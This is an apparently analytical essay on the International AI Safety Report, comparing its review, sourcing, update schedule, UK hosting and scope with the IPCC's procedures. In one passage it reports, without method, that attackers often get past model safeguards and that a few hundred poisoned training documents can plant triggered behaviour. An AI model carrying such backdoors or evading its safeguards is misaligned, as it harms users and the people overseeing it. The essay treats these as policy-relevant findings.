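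- Progress accelerates. AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

All four scenarios were called plausible, and none was given a probability. The IPCC treats its emissions scenarios in much the same way. This is honest, but it does not help a government decide how much to spend preparing for each scenario.

The forecasts do include probabilities. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and skilled forecasters, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would correctly answer 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by 2027, and a 50% chance that it would answer 75% of them by 2030. People can later check numerical forecasts against what happened, which they can't do with a statement like "some experts expect rapid progress".

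Numbers also show the size of a disagreement. In a pilot study cited in the 2026 edition, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. In IPCC terms, those answers mean "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Estimates rose to 18% for a future in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. From these figures, a policymaker can see how far apart the two groups are and which development would change forecasters' minds. However, these forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, and it is harder to agree on a number for the harm that might follow.

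### Sources without peer review

AI researchers often publish important work without waiting for peer review. Pouget and colleagues explain that an assessment restricted to peer-reviewed papers would miss some of the most rigorous new research, and that companies keep much of the latest data to themselves.

The Report therefore had to judge quality in another way. The interim edition's criteria were originality, influence, openness about methods and limitations, engagement with earlier research, and fair discussion of possible objections. These are sensible, but influence is a better test of an established paper than of one released a month before the deadline, and recent papers are the ones that most need an exception from peer review.

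The IPCC is less strict about peer review than many people assume. Its authors should give priority to peer-reviewed work, but they may also use conference proceedings, reports from governments, companies and research institutions, and some unpublished material. The IPCC attaches conditions to this:

- The authors of each chapter must check the quality and validity of every source before using it.
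- If a source is not publicly or commercially available, they must send a copy to the IPCC's staff. Reviewers can ask to see it, and the IPCC keeps it after publication.
- Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information.
- Blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications are not acceptable at all.

The IPCC has good reason to be careful. Its 2007 volume on climate impacts included the badly wrong claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim came from a report by the conservation group WWF that had not been peer reviewed. This was the best known of the mistakes that led to the 2010 review of the IPCC.

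The IPCC's ban on blogs would cause the most trouble for the Report, because AI companies announce many of their findings on their own websites. Authors would have to argue about whether a company's account of its new model was a permitted industry report or a banned blog post. The Report's writers use such material and warn readers by putting an asterisk on any reference published by an AI company and any preprint whose authors mostly work for one. In the 2026 edition's list of AI systems, the references for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have asterisks, while the one for Apertus, a public Swiss model, does not.

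The asterisk shows where a claim comes from but not whether anyone has checked it. The IPCC's arrangements for unpublished material would be hard to copy, since companies would rarely let reviewers see confidential data. According to Pouget and colleagues, the interim edition relied entirely on published sources and had no way to include proprietary or classified information. The fast pace of AI research is a convincing reason to accept preprints, but a weaker reason to have no procedure for checking them beyond the writers' own judgement.

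### Who reviews the drafts and who can see the comments

Review of the Report has become much broader since 2024. For the interim edition, Bengio excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest. The Secretariat thanked only five organisations for comments, all based in the UK, including the government institute that hosted the Secretariat. Bengio said afterwards that he wanted broader input, and he called for evidence from companies and civil society.

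Bengio and colleagues name 30 civil society organisations, 18 companies and about 70 informal reviewers who commented on the 2026 edition alongside the Expert Advisory Panel and the senior advisers. The civil society organisations ranged from the Royal Society in London to the African Centre for Technology Studies. The companies included LG AI Research and Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. None of the large Chinese developers is on the list, although the edition's examples of AI systems include models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent.

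Five of the 30 civil society groups that reviewed the AI report, including the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also had someone on the writing team, though the individual reviewers may have been different people. The same overlap must often occur at the IPCC, where large research institutes supply both authors and reviewers. But the IPCC also has Review Editors, who check that authors take the comments seriously.

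The IPCC's review is much larger. Co-chairs must invite as wide a group of experts as possible, and in practice people with relevant expertise can volunteer. Working Group I received about 78,000 comments on the drafts of its 2021 volume. The IPCC releases the drafts, comments and responses only after governments have accepted the report.

The Report appears to publish no reviewer comments. The 2024 rules do not call for publishing them, the 2026 edition's account of its review process does not mention it, and the only individual objections on record are the two notes from the Irish panel member. Readers can therefore find out that Meta and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 draft, but not what they wanted to change. The lack of published comments is more serious for company reviewers than for academics, because the Report assesses the companies' products. Someone who suspects that an oil producer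 influenced an IPCC chapter can look up the producer's comments and the authors' replies.

The Secretariat could publish the comments after the Report to avoid delaying it. Some companies might be less frank or refuse to take part, and the Secretariat would need time to prepare the files. But weak scientific agreement is a reason to publish the comments, because they would show what experts disagree about and how the writers dealt with those disagreements.

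### Whether weaker agreement explains the Report's procedure

The explanation depends on three claims: that scientists agree less about AI risks than about climate change, that a procedure like the IPCC's could not work for science this unsettled, and that the founders rejected the IPCC's procedure for this reason.

There is good evidence that scientists agree less about AI than about climate change. The interim edition described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science". In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% put the chance of advanced AI leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. This variation suggests that many respondents did not have firm views. Climate scientists still disagree about many things, but they agree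 that people are warming the planet, which the IPCC called "unequivocal" in 2021.

AI researchers also disagree about more practical matters. Bommasani's two examples are which tests of a model people should trust and whether regulators should decide which models to cover based on the computing power used to train them. He notes that some experts expect AI to replace human labour entirely by 2027, while others expect it to be an important but normal technology.

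Still, agreement varies by subject. Bengio and colleagues write that the evidence is now robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, while the evidence for risks from future capabilities relies more on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. They focused the 2026 edition on "emerging risks" partly because scientific understanding was most limited there. Some of the lack of agreement in the Report therefore results from the scope Bengio chose. If governments had wanted to approve something, they could have started with the better-understood risks.

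The claim that unsettled science cannot go through IPCC procedures is much weaker, because climate science was unsettled when the IPCC began. The summary of the IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, said it was certain that human emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect. But it also said that the warming so far could be largely natural, and that scientists were unlikely to detect the human effect unequivocally for a decade or more. Bommasani writes that climate scientists had also "vehemently disagreed" and reached consensus through the IPCC only with sustained effort.

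In Madrid in 1995, governments went through the next Working Group I summary line by line and approved the cautious statement that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate." As the evidence improved, later summaries became more definite that human influence was the main cause of recent warming, calling this "likely" in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. Governments had been approving these statements for a quarter of a century before the IPCC called human-caused warming unequivocal.

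Governments could approve a statement that experts disagree about loss of control and have no agreed method for estimating the risk. They approved something similar about climate sensitivity in 2013. A useful summary would still be harder to write than one about climate change, because climate science had basic physics to rely on even in 1990, while AI researchers have no comparable theory to predict what a more capable model will do.

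A better objection is that uncertain findings are easier to weaken. An author with strong evidence can tell a delegate that a change would be false, whereas an author who relies on judgement has less evidence to cite. The procedure can also hurt the scientists. After the Madrid session, Ben Santer revised his chapter to take account of comments and match the summary, and critics publicly accused him of altering the science for political reasons. Both problems are real, but Pouget and colleagues knew that findings could be weakened and still recommended that the UN try a process like the IPCC's for AI.

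There is very little evidence that weak agreement was the founders' reason. The interim edition did say that a scientific consensus on the risks was "still being forged", but it said this to explain why it often did not put forward confident views, and did not connect it with the role of governments. The founders may have had weak agreement in mind without writing it down, since leading AI researchers were already arguing in public about catastrophic risks in 2023.

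The founders would probably have designed the procedure differently if disagreement among scientists had been their main concern. A field with deep disagreements needs independent editors, published comments and a common scale for uncertainty more than other fields do, but the founders required none of these. They gave the final decision on every sentence to one scientist, who was already well known for his position in the debate.

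## Annual editions, interim updates and the pace of AI

The Report's founders apparently never said that they kept governments out of the text because scientific agreement was weak. There is better evidence that the pace of AI affected the Report's procedures, since its writers have publicly given that pace as the reason for one change. In October 2025 they began to issue Key Updates between full editions because they thought one report a year was too slow. The IPCC takes six to eight years to complete each assessment.

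### Two updates in six weeks

*First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) said that AI was moving too quickly for a yearly publication, because significant changes could happen within months and "sometimes weeks". Bengio and the two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, made the same case to a wider audience in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025), published on the same day as the update, 15 October. They recalled that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were new and their implications uncertain when the first full edition appeared in January, but that millions of people used them every day nine months later.

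The first update covers capabilities and their implications for several risks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, the best models answered about 26% correctly in August 2025, compared with less than 5% for models from early 2024. Bengio and colleagues also reported that several developers had added safeguards to their newest models to prevent people from misusing the information the models could provide about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Overall figures for jobs and wages had changed little.

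The second update, published six weeks later, covered safeguards and risk management. It reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time, and that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could let an attacker trigger unwanted behaviour. At least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

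Both updates are much shorter than the February 2026 edition, which runs to 220 pages according to Transformer. Clare and Prunkl led both, with 16 other writers on the first and 11 on the second, fewer than the 31 on the full edition.

The updates spread new evidence unevenly over the year. The first came 37 weeks after the January edition, and the second only ten weeks before the next full one. Bengio and colleagues describe February to July 2025 as the planning phase of the 2026 edition, so there may not have been enough writers in place for a spring update. The updates also previewed parts of the February edition, which repeats the first update's gold-medal scores on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and the second update's count of 12 companies.

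No third update seems to have come out by early October 2026. *First key update* (2025), a web page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources that was last revised on 1 June 2026, lists only two. On the 2025 timetable, a third would not be late yet, because only 35 weeks have passed since the February edition. But that is a long gap for a publication meant to report changes within months or weeks.

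### Whether the advisory panel reviewed the updates

The Expert Advisory Panel probably commented on the updates, but the evidence is weak. Both updates include a sentence about technical feedback from the panel, but the same sentence appears in the February edition, so it may be a standard description of the panel's role rather than a record of what members did each time.

The full edition describes its review process and lists the companies and civil society groups that took part. No comparable account was published for the updates. Their acknowledgements list five outside researchers who provided support and comments on the first update and three who did so on the second. The updates also list 23 senior advisers without describing what they did.

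On its page, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources names Liming Zhu, of the national science agency, as the country's panel member, so Australia had filled the seat that was empty in July 2025. The page also lists four Australian organisations as contributors. All four reviewed the February edition, so the department may have copied their names from there, or they may have commented on the update as well, and no published rule settles which.

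Although little is on record, the publicity for the updates claimed that countries backed the Report. AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) and *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), both press releases carried by the Australian news agency, describe the Report as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations". Bengio and colleagues likewise wrote that the first update maintained the Report's "backing of 30 countries". The journalists who later wrote that countries had backed the February edition were therefore repeating a claim that Bengio and his lead writers had made.

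### The IPCC's cycle and its faster publications

The IPCC works on a much larger scale. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) dates the sixth assessment from 2015 to 2023. That assessment had more than 700 selected authors, thousands of expert reviewers and a full text of about 8,000 pages. The seventh began in 2023 and should end in 2029 or 2030.

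The IPCC gives governments some reports before an assessment cycle ends. During the sixth assessment, it released three Special Reports, three Working Group volumes and the Synthesis Report between October 2018 and March 2023, or roughly one every eight months. But each covered a different subject, so readers who wanted newer evidence on a subject usually had to wait for the next cycle.

A Special Report is faster to produce than a full assessment, but it goes through the same rounds of review and line-by-line approval. Countries asked for the Special Report on 1.5°C of warming at the Paris climate conference in December 2015, and governments approved its summary in October 2018, nearly three years later.

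Technical Papers have shorter reviews. Experts and governments get at least four weeks to comment on the first draft, and governments get at least four more on the revised one (IPCC procedures). But work on a paper can start only if the plenary decides it should, or if the UN climate convention's bodies formally request the paper and the Bureau agrees. A Technical Paper may also use only material from earlier IPCC reports. Under the same rule, an update on reasoning models could have used only what the January edition contained, so it could not have reported anything new.

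The IPCC can publish new material quickly as workshop proceedings, but these do not count as IPCC findings. It therefore has no equivalent of a Key Update, in which the people responsible for the main assessment revise its findings between editions.

Even the dates of the main reports depend on consensus. In January 2024, governments agreed that the seventh assessment would have the usual three volumes and that the Synthesis Report should follow by late 2029, but they could not agree on when to publish the volumes. The EU, many small island states and others want them in time for 2028, when countries will next review their collective progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Saudi Arabia and others object that a shorter timetable would leave developing countries too little time to contribute research and review drafts. In October 2026, Reuters still described the dispute as a deadlock.

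The Report published its rules, three editions and two Key Updates in less time than that. The comparison is slightly unfair to the IPCC, whose authors began work on the seventh assessment while governments argued about its dates. But it shows how much time a body can lose when a minority of its members can delay its schedule. Because the dispute is about dates rather than findings, the delay comes from the need for consensus among governments and would exist even if they never approved a summary line by line.

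### Fitting IPCC review into the Report's calendar

The IPCC's review periods give a rough idea of whether the Report could have met its deadlines under the IPCC's rules. Experts would have eight weeks, governments and experts together would have another eight, and governments would then have eight more for last comments on the summary (the general minimum for a government review). That makes 24 weeks before the plenary opens, or 22 if experts get only the minimum of six.

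If each edition of the Report had needed 24 weeks of review, the calendar would have looked like this:

| Edition | Time available | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 15 weeks from the rules of 1 February 2024 | None: 9 weeks short |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 37 weeks from the interim edition | 13 weeks |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | 53 weeks from the first full edition | 29 weeks |

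The interim edition could not have gone through normal IPCC review. Even counting from the Bletchley summit, which gives 28 weeks, that review would have left the Chair only four weeks to appoint a team, write a first draft and revise it twice.

The second full edition could have done so in principle, but the 24 weeks include no time for authors to read comments and rewrite. If they took four weeks after each of the first two rounds and two weeks after the last, and the plenary lasted one week, 18 weeks of the year would remain for agreeing an outline, choosing authors and writing the first draft. An existing team could do that, but it would be very difficult for one that has to wait for government nominations.

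It would also have meant giving up the schedule the team followed. Planning lasted until July 2025, about 27 weeks before publication, so 24 weeks of review would have left less than a month for writing.

The IPCC's plenary can shorten the review periods, though. The Synthesis Report already has a lighter procedure, in which experts and governments review one draft together for at least eight weeks, and governments receive the revised version eight weeks before the session. Those 16 weeks would have fitted easily into the year before the February 2026 edition. Three four-week rounds, modelled on the procedure for Technical Papers, would take only 12 weeks. If the governments at Bletchley had agreed to that schedule in November 2023, even the interim edition might have been able to follow it, although the writers would have had to start almost at once.

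A shorter review would have drawbacks. The IPCC's long rounds give small ministries time to find someone who can read a technical draft, as some developing countries are now arguing about the seventh assessment. But the Report's 2024 rules set no minimum time for comments, so they did not guarantee small ministries that time either.

### How quickly the findings age

The stronger version of the explanation based on AI's pace is that evidence goes out of date, whatever the deadline. The February 2026 edition is a good place to test this because some of its statements are specific enough to compare with later measurements.

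Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could "reliably" handle some coding jobs that take a person roughly 30 minutes, compared with less than ten minutes a year earlier. The first Key Update, published four months before, had given a figure of over two hours, but for tasks that the best systems completed half the time. "Reliably" presumably means a higher success rate, such as 80%, so the smaller figure probably reflects a stricter measure rather than a decline in ability. The press release for the February edition apparently used the lower success rate, because it said that AI could complete some software tasks of "multiple hours" (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report).

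METR, a research organisation, measures these task lengths by the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a 50% success rate on tasks of 320 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put the figure for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The estimate had risen from "multiple hours" to at least two working days within about three months of publication.

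METR's later figures are harder to compare with the half-hour statement. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete with an 80% success rate was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, half an hour in February would have grown to nearly two hours by October. This is an extrapolation, but the original figure is almost certainly too low by now.

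The edition's projection has aged too. Antena 3's *Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari*, a Romanian summary based on The Guardian's coverage, reports that the edition used a trend of task lengths doubling every seven months, so AI might handle tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Starting from half an hour in February 2026, this rate gives two-hour tasks in April 2027 and tasks of three working days in 2029. If the length doubles every four months, AI could handle the same tasks in October 2026 and at the end of 2027.

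A doubling time of seven months was a fair summary of the trend since 2019. But on 29 January 2026, five days before the edition came out, METR reported that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. The writers could hardly have rewritten a 220-page text in that time. They could have used a Key Update in the spring to tell governments that the faster rate was becoming more plausible.

The edition's expert forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark became even more outdated. It gave AI an even chance of solving 75% of the easier problems by 2030. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues put the best score on the benchmark at about 25%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then solved 97.6% of the problems in the hardest tier. The forecast was about the easier problems, and Epoch AI, which owns the benchmark, had corrected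 many faulty problems in June. Still, a model that can solve nearly all the hardest problems has very likely passed 75% on the easier ones, more than three years before the forecast date.

Sometimes the benchmark itself stops being useful. The first Key Update used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, to show how quickly AI coding had improved. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, which models had often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. Some models had also seen problems from the set in training (The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). Bengio and colleagues had already warned that models might have memorised some of the problems.

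Other findings have lasted much better. The first Key Update concluded that AI had changed overall employment very little, and this was still roughly right in August 2026. That month Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found no broad loss of jobs. But they also found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers, and a careful update would now include this. Findings about society seem to change over a year or more, whereas statements about what the best model can do may be wrong within a few months.

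### Which departures pace explains

The pace of AI development explains the Key Updates well. The writers gave it as their reason at the time, and the way the February edition has aged shows that they were right to worry. If anything, the updates have been too infrequent to keep up with it.

The pace of AI also explains why the editions come out yearly instead of every six or seven years, though the summits gave the writers deadlines as well. That pace is also the reason given in the 2024 rules for accepting sources without peer review. If the writers waited for journals to publish studies of new models, the report would mostly describe models that people had stopped using.

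Pace is a weaker explanation for the Chair's final authority. That authority helped Bengio appoint writers quickly in early 2024, but he seems to have kept control of the wording even for an edition that took a full year, when a small committee would have had time to agree on it. Pace explains even less why comments aren't published and chapters don't each have an independent editor, since neither practice would have to delay publication.

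If the main concern is that evidence ages, the important delay is the time between the last chance to add evidence and publication. IPCC authors can add new studies between review rounds. For Working Group I's 2021 volume, they could use papers that journals had accepted by 31 January, and governments approved the summary about six months later, in early August. Work on the Report's January 2025 edition stopped eight weeks before it was published.

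A measure that doubles every four months would nearly triple in six months but grow by only about 40% in eight weeks. The Report's procedure therefore has an advantage over the IPCC's on the fastest-moving findings. But the same measure would grow by only about 4% during a week in plenary, which is much less than the uncertainty in any of METR's figures.

A short session would not have needed much more than a day or two, either. The February edition's executive summary is three pages long. In Interlaken in 2023, where up to 195 countries were entitled to speak, governments took seven days to approve a summary that Buck and colleagues count as 34 pages, or about five pages a day. Thirty governments working at half that speed would have finished three pages in a little over a day. They might have added text, as governments did to the Working Group III summary in 2022, but they could have agreed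 a page limit beforehand. None of the published documents explains why the founders did not try a short session.

The best reply on the founders' behalf is that preparation, not the approval session, took most of the IPCC's time. During the sixth assessment, governments approved seven summaries in sessions that mostly lasted a week or two. At two weeks each, the sessions would have taken 14 weeks out of about 400. Authors and officials spent the rest agreeing outlines, choosing authors, writing, reviewing and working out national positions. A delegate cannot sensibly approve a sentence about biological weapons until specialists at home have read the evidence and several ministries have agreed on what to say. On this view, even a one-day session would have needed months of preparation to be more than a formality.

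This is mostly right about the IPCC, but the Report's process already includes some of that preparation. Panel members comment on a draft and later see a near-final version, and many of them are officials who could have consulted their ministries at that stage. Approval would have required one more step, with each government instructing its nominee and giving them authority to agree. That could take weeks in a large administration, but probably not a year.

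AI might also shorten the preparation. Buck and colleagues imagine AI agents continuously screening climate research and updating draft chapters for the authors to check. They suggest that line-by-line approval by governments might then seem outdated. But they also argue that much of the IPCC's value lies in the discussions through which scientists and governments come to accept a common account, and that AI could undermine this process even if it produced a good synthesis. If machines did most of the reading, diplomacy would take up a larger share of the time and would be the most important part for governments to keep.

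The founders may have worried more about deadlock than about the length of a session, since one objection could have delayed publication beyond a summit. The IPCC's argument over dates suggests that this fear was reasonable. But a deadline with a fallback would have prevented such a delay. Governments could have had two days to agree on the executive summary, and if they failed, Bengio would have published his own version and listed the disputed sentences. This rule would have added very little time, but it would have required 30 governments to take a public position on what AI can do and how dangerous it is. A faster timetable would not have made that easier for them.

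## The case for political convenience

The third explanation is political convenience. On this view, the founders chose a procedure that countries would readily accept or that would produce a report quickly, regardless of whether it suited the subject.

Deliberate insulation is a rival explanation, in which the founders kept governments away from the text to protect the findings. Both predict a report that no government approves, so the lack of approval can't show which is right. Four other kinds of evidence could:

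- Reasons given at the time. The clearest evidence would be a record of the founders discussing government approval and rejecting it.
- The position of the host. Insulation should protect the text from every government, including the one that employs the staff. Convenience would leave the host to run whatever it could run fastest.
- Openness about what governments ask for. Publishing their comments would discourage self-serving requests, but it might also discourage some governments from joining.
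- Events after the first deadline. Founders who cared about insulation would want to make it permanent, whereas a shortcut tends to last only until somebody objects or has time to replace it.

### From Sunak's proposal to the 2024 rules

Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, proposed the Report on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he said that countries had no shared understanding of AI's risks and that the technology was developing at "breath taking speed". Inspired by the IPCC, he wanted to set up a "truly global expert panel", nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, to publish a report on the state of the science. He did not mention governments approving the text.

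A week later, the UK government's founding statement of 2 November set out a different plan, in which Bengio would chair the Report with the support of "leading AI academics" and the nominated panel would only advise. Sunak's closing speech that day, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), still described a global expert panel that would publish a report. He may have been simplifying. But if his first description was accurate, the governments' nominees went from publishing the report to advising on it within a week, and none of the founding documents explains why.

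British accounts also differ on what the other countries decided. In a press release, the UK government (2023) said they had "agreed" that Bengio would lead the work. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament said only that the countries had "welcomed the UK's initiative" and that the UK had commissioned Bengio. Bengio, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, traced his mandate to "a resolution taken by 30 countries". The founding statement is closest to the ministerial version, because in it the countries agreed to support a report and the UK chose the report's chair "as host".

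The statement did not give Bengio the final say over the wording. The UK published that rule, which most clearly separates the Report from the IPCC, three months later, in procedures that it set on its own, according to Pouget and colleagues. Agreement was probably easier because the countries at Bletchley promised their support before the rule was published. In November they had little to object to, and by February a government that disliked the rules would have had to back out of a project it had publicly welcomed.

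The summits also set the timetable. The founding statement promised publication before the next summit, and the UK government's 2024 rules scheduled one publication for the second quarter of 2024 and another for the fourth. At Bletchley, France had agreed to host the next in-person summit about a year later. It was not held until February 2025, which probably explains why the second publication slipped to the end of January. The 2026 edition came out about two weeks before the Delhi summit.

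Those deadlines had benefits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* counts the Report among the summits' early achievements and partly credits their regular schedule, although it also calls the series "an improvised sequence". But the science did not require a report by May 2024. The interim edition had no time for a review like the IPCC's because governments had arranged a summit for that month, so the diplomatic calendar caused some of the haste that people might attribute to AI.

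### The earlier Franco-Canadian panel

The UK had already seen governments try to set up an IPCC for AI. President Emmanuel Macron proposed one in March 2018 when he released France's AI strategy, according to the United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*. That June he and Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, announced that they would create it together. The mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada called for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence that would write reports and assessments "at the request of its members". Its possible themes included privacy, human rights, equity and the future of work.

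By May 2019 the plan had grown to include a steering committee, a secretariat, several working groups and a yearly plenary of experts, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). Participants would also commit to a declaration of ten shared values. The UK had expressed interest, as had Germany, India, Italy, Japan, New Zealand and the EU. France and Canada intended to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz later that year.

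They missed that date. In January 2020, *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020) reported that the panel had been renamed the Global Partnership on AI but still had not quite started work. The United States was the only G7 country outside it. The first Trump administration thought that too much focus on regulation would hold back American innovation. The United States joined in May 2020, after a year of negotiations and changes to the partnership's scope. Michael Kratsios, who would lead the American delegation to Delhi six years later, said the United States had worked hard to make clear that the partnership would not be "a standard-setting or policy-making body" (*US Joins International AI Panel*, an Associated Press story in Manufacturing Business Technology).

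The partnership finally launched in June 2020 with 15 founding members, including the UK. Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* reports that it would carry out research and pilot projects and have a secretariat at the OECD. Bengio co-chaired the working group on responsible AI. The partnership seems never to have produced a regular assessment like the IPCC's. In July 2024 it combined with the OECD's own AI programme. The arrangement covered 44 countries, according to the OECD (2024). Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge* reports that one aim was to reduce costs and duplication.

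The partnership launched 27 months after Macron's proposal, while the Report's interim edition came out less than seven months after Sunak's. The UK saved much of that time by not creating an organisation, so governments did not have to negotiate membership rules, a declaration of values or a shared budget. Both the UK and Bengio had been involved in the partnership and probably knew how long one large government could hold it up. No founding document mentions this lesson, though, and the November 2023 statement refers to the partnership only as one of the initiatives that the Report would complement.

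The episode is also better evidence about setting up a body than about approving a text. The Americans objected to regulation, and the panel's founders never reached a dispute over the wording of an assessment. A wish to avoid the same delay would explain why the UK appointed the Chair and supplied the staff itself, but not why the advisers had no vote once 30 countries had nominated them.

### Who wanted politics kept out

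Others had argued for insulation well before Bletchley. When the Franco-Canadian panel was still being formed, Nature's editors wrote in *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019) that it should be "shielded from undue influence".

A week before Sunak's speech, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, published *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) in the Financial Times. They wanted a panel led by researchers "rather than political appointees or diplomats". This is slightly odd for a panel modelled on the IPCC, where diplomats approve the summaries. The day after the speech, Suleyman, Schmidt and five others set out design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). One was "minimizing entanglement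 with politics", by which they mainly meant that the panel should not regulate or make policy. They also wanted independence from political interference and stable funding.

Both insulation and convenience were under discussion that month. In the same newspaper article, Suleyman and Schmidt recommended their panel as "above all achievable" and "cheap to run".

Sunak described taking inspiration from the IPCC in nearly the same words as the article, so his staff may well have read it. He did not repeat its argument about diplomats. He worried instead about the influence of companies, which he thought should not be "marking their own homework", and he thought that "only governments can properly assess the risks" to national security. Keeping governments away from an assessment was therefore probably not his main aim. He also said that the UK would not "rush to regulate" and that leadership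 in safe AI would bring it jobs and investment. A prestigious report with no policy recommendations suited both aims.

The best evidence for insulation is Bengio's statement in his forewords that the UK's agreement to complete independence had been important to him. He may have made it a condition of taking the job. If so, the UK gave the Chair final authority partly to recruit an eminent scientist quickly, and insulation and convenience were both reasons for the rule. This is a guess, because neither side has published the terms of his appointment.

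### What the UK controls

To protect the text from governments, the founders would have had to limit the host government's influence too, and they did little to limit it. The Secretariat works inside a government body, the AI Security Institute. In May 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, listed the interim edition as its own "Product 3" in an account of its work that also covered its software for testing models.

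The British Crown also owns the text. The 2024 rules made the first two publications Crown copyright, and the 2026 edition has a similar notice, with a contact address at the UK's science department (Bengio and colleagues). But the UK could not easily use its ownership to suppress a finding, because the Open Government Licence, which covers the 2026 edition, lets anyone copy and adapt the text as long as they credit the source.

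Paragraph 3 of the rules contains a more important clause, on confidentiality. The process should be open and publicly known, "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". The clause is not limited to British secrets, and the rules do not specify who decides what counts as confidential. Because the clause applies to the process, it gives nobody a right to remove a finding. However, a government could cite it to keep its comments on a draft private.

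If insulation had been the priority, publishing those comments would have been an easy way to achieve it, because officials are more careful about what they ask for when outsiders will read it. Convenience explains the clause better, since governments will join more readily if their requests can stay secret. The clause may also be routine wording from a department that handles classified material, and there is no public sign that any government has used it.

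The UK never claimed that it should host the Report permanently. The 2024 rules required the Secretariat to explore options for the years after 2024, with the aim of announcing a plan before the second publication. On the day of that publication, the UK government announced only that it had agreed with the participating countries to carry on for the time being. In the accompanying press release, the French minister Clara Chappaz said that the work "must be perpetuated in the long term".

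By early October 2026 the countries had apparently not found a permanent host, and the 2026 edition does not name one. The Report now has its own website, but that does not give it a budget, an owner or a legal identity separate from the UK.

In 2024 Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates to take over the annual report:

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness to disputes | Global inclusiveness |
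|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The International Science Council, a non-governmental body that links scientific organisations, looks like the host best insulated from political pressure, but much of its funding comes project by project. The OECD needs the consensus of its 38 member states. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the safety institutes have since renamed their network and made the UK its coordinator. Moving the Report to that network would therefore not take it very far from its present host.

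Each move would require somebody to negotiate and probably to pay, while the present arrangement requires nothing new from the other countries, so convenience explains quite well why a temporary host is still in place almost three years after Bletchley. But the arrangement also leaves the Report dependent on one country's priorities. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes a "sharp turn" in British AI policy and warns that ambitious international plans are fragile. A future British government could end its support without breaking any treaty.

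### The narrower scope of 2026

Bengio narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", dropping bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. This decision is a more recent test of whether politics shapes the Report. He wanted to complement the UN Scientific Panel, and he argued in his foreword that rigorous analysis is especially valuable at the frontier of AI, where uncertainty is high.

The founding documents support him. The November 2023 statement called for a "narrowly defined scope" and a focus on frontier models, so the change partly returned the Report to its original purpose. The change also closely matches the division of labour that Pouget and colleagues had recommended.

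The handover to the UN is the weaker part of his explanation. The planning phase for the 2026 edition ended in July 2025, and the UN General Assembly did not appoint the members of its panel until February 2026, the month the edition came out. So the writers were leaving subjects to a body that had not yet started work. Bengio also wrote that the decision followed "extensive consultation", but the edition does not identify the people he consulted or give the number who disagreed.

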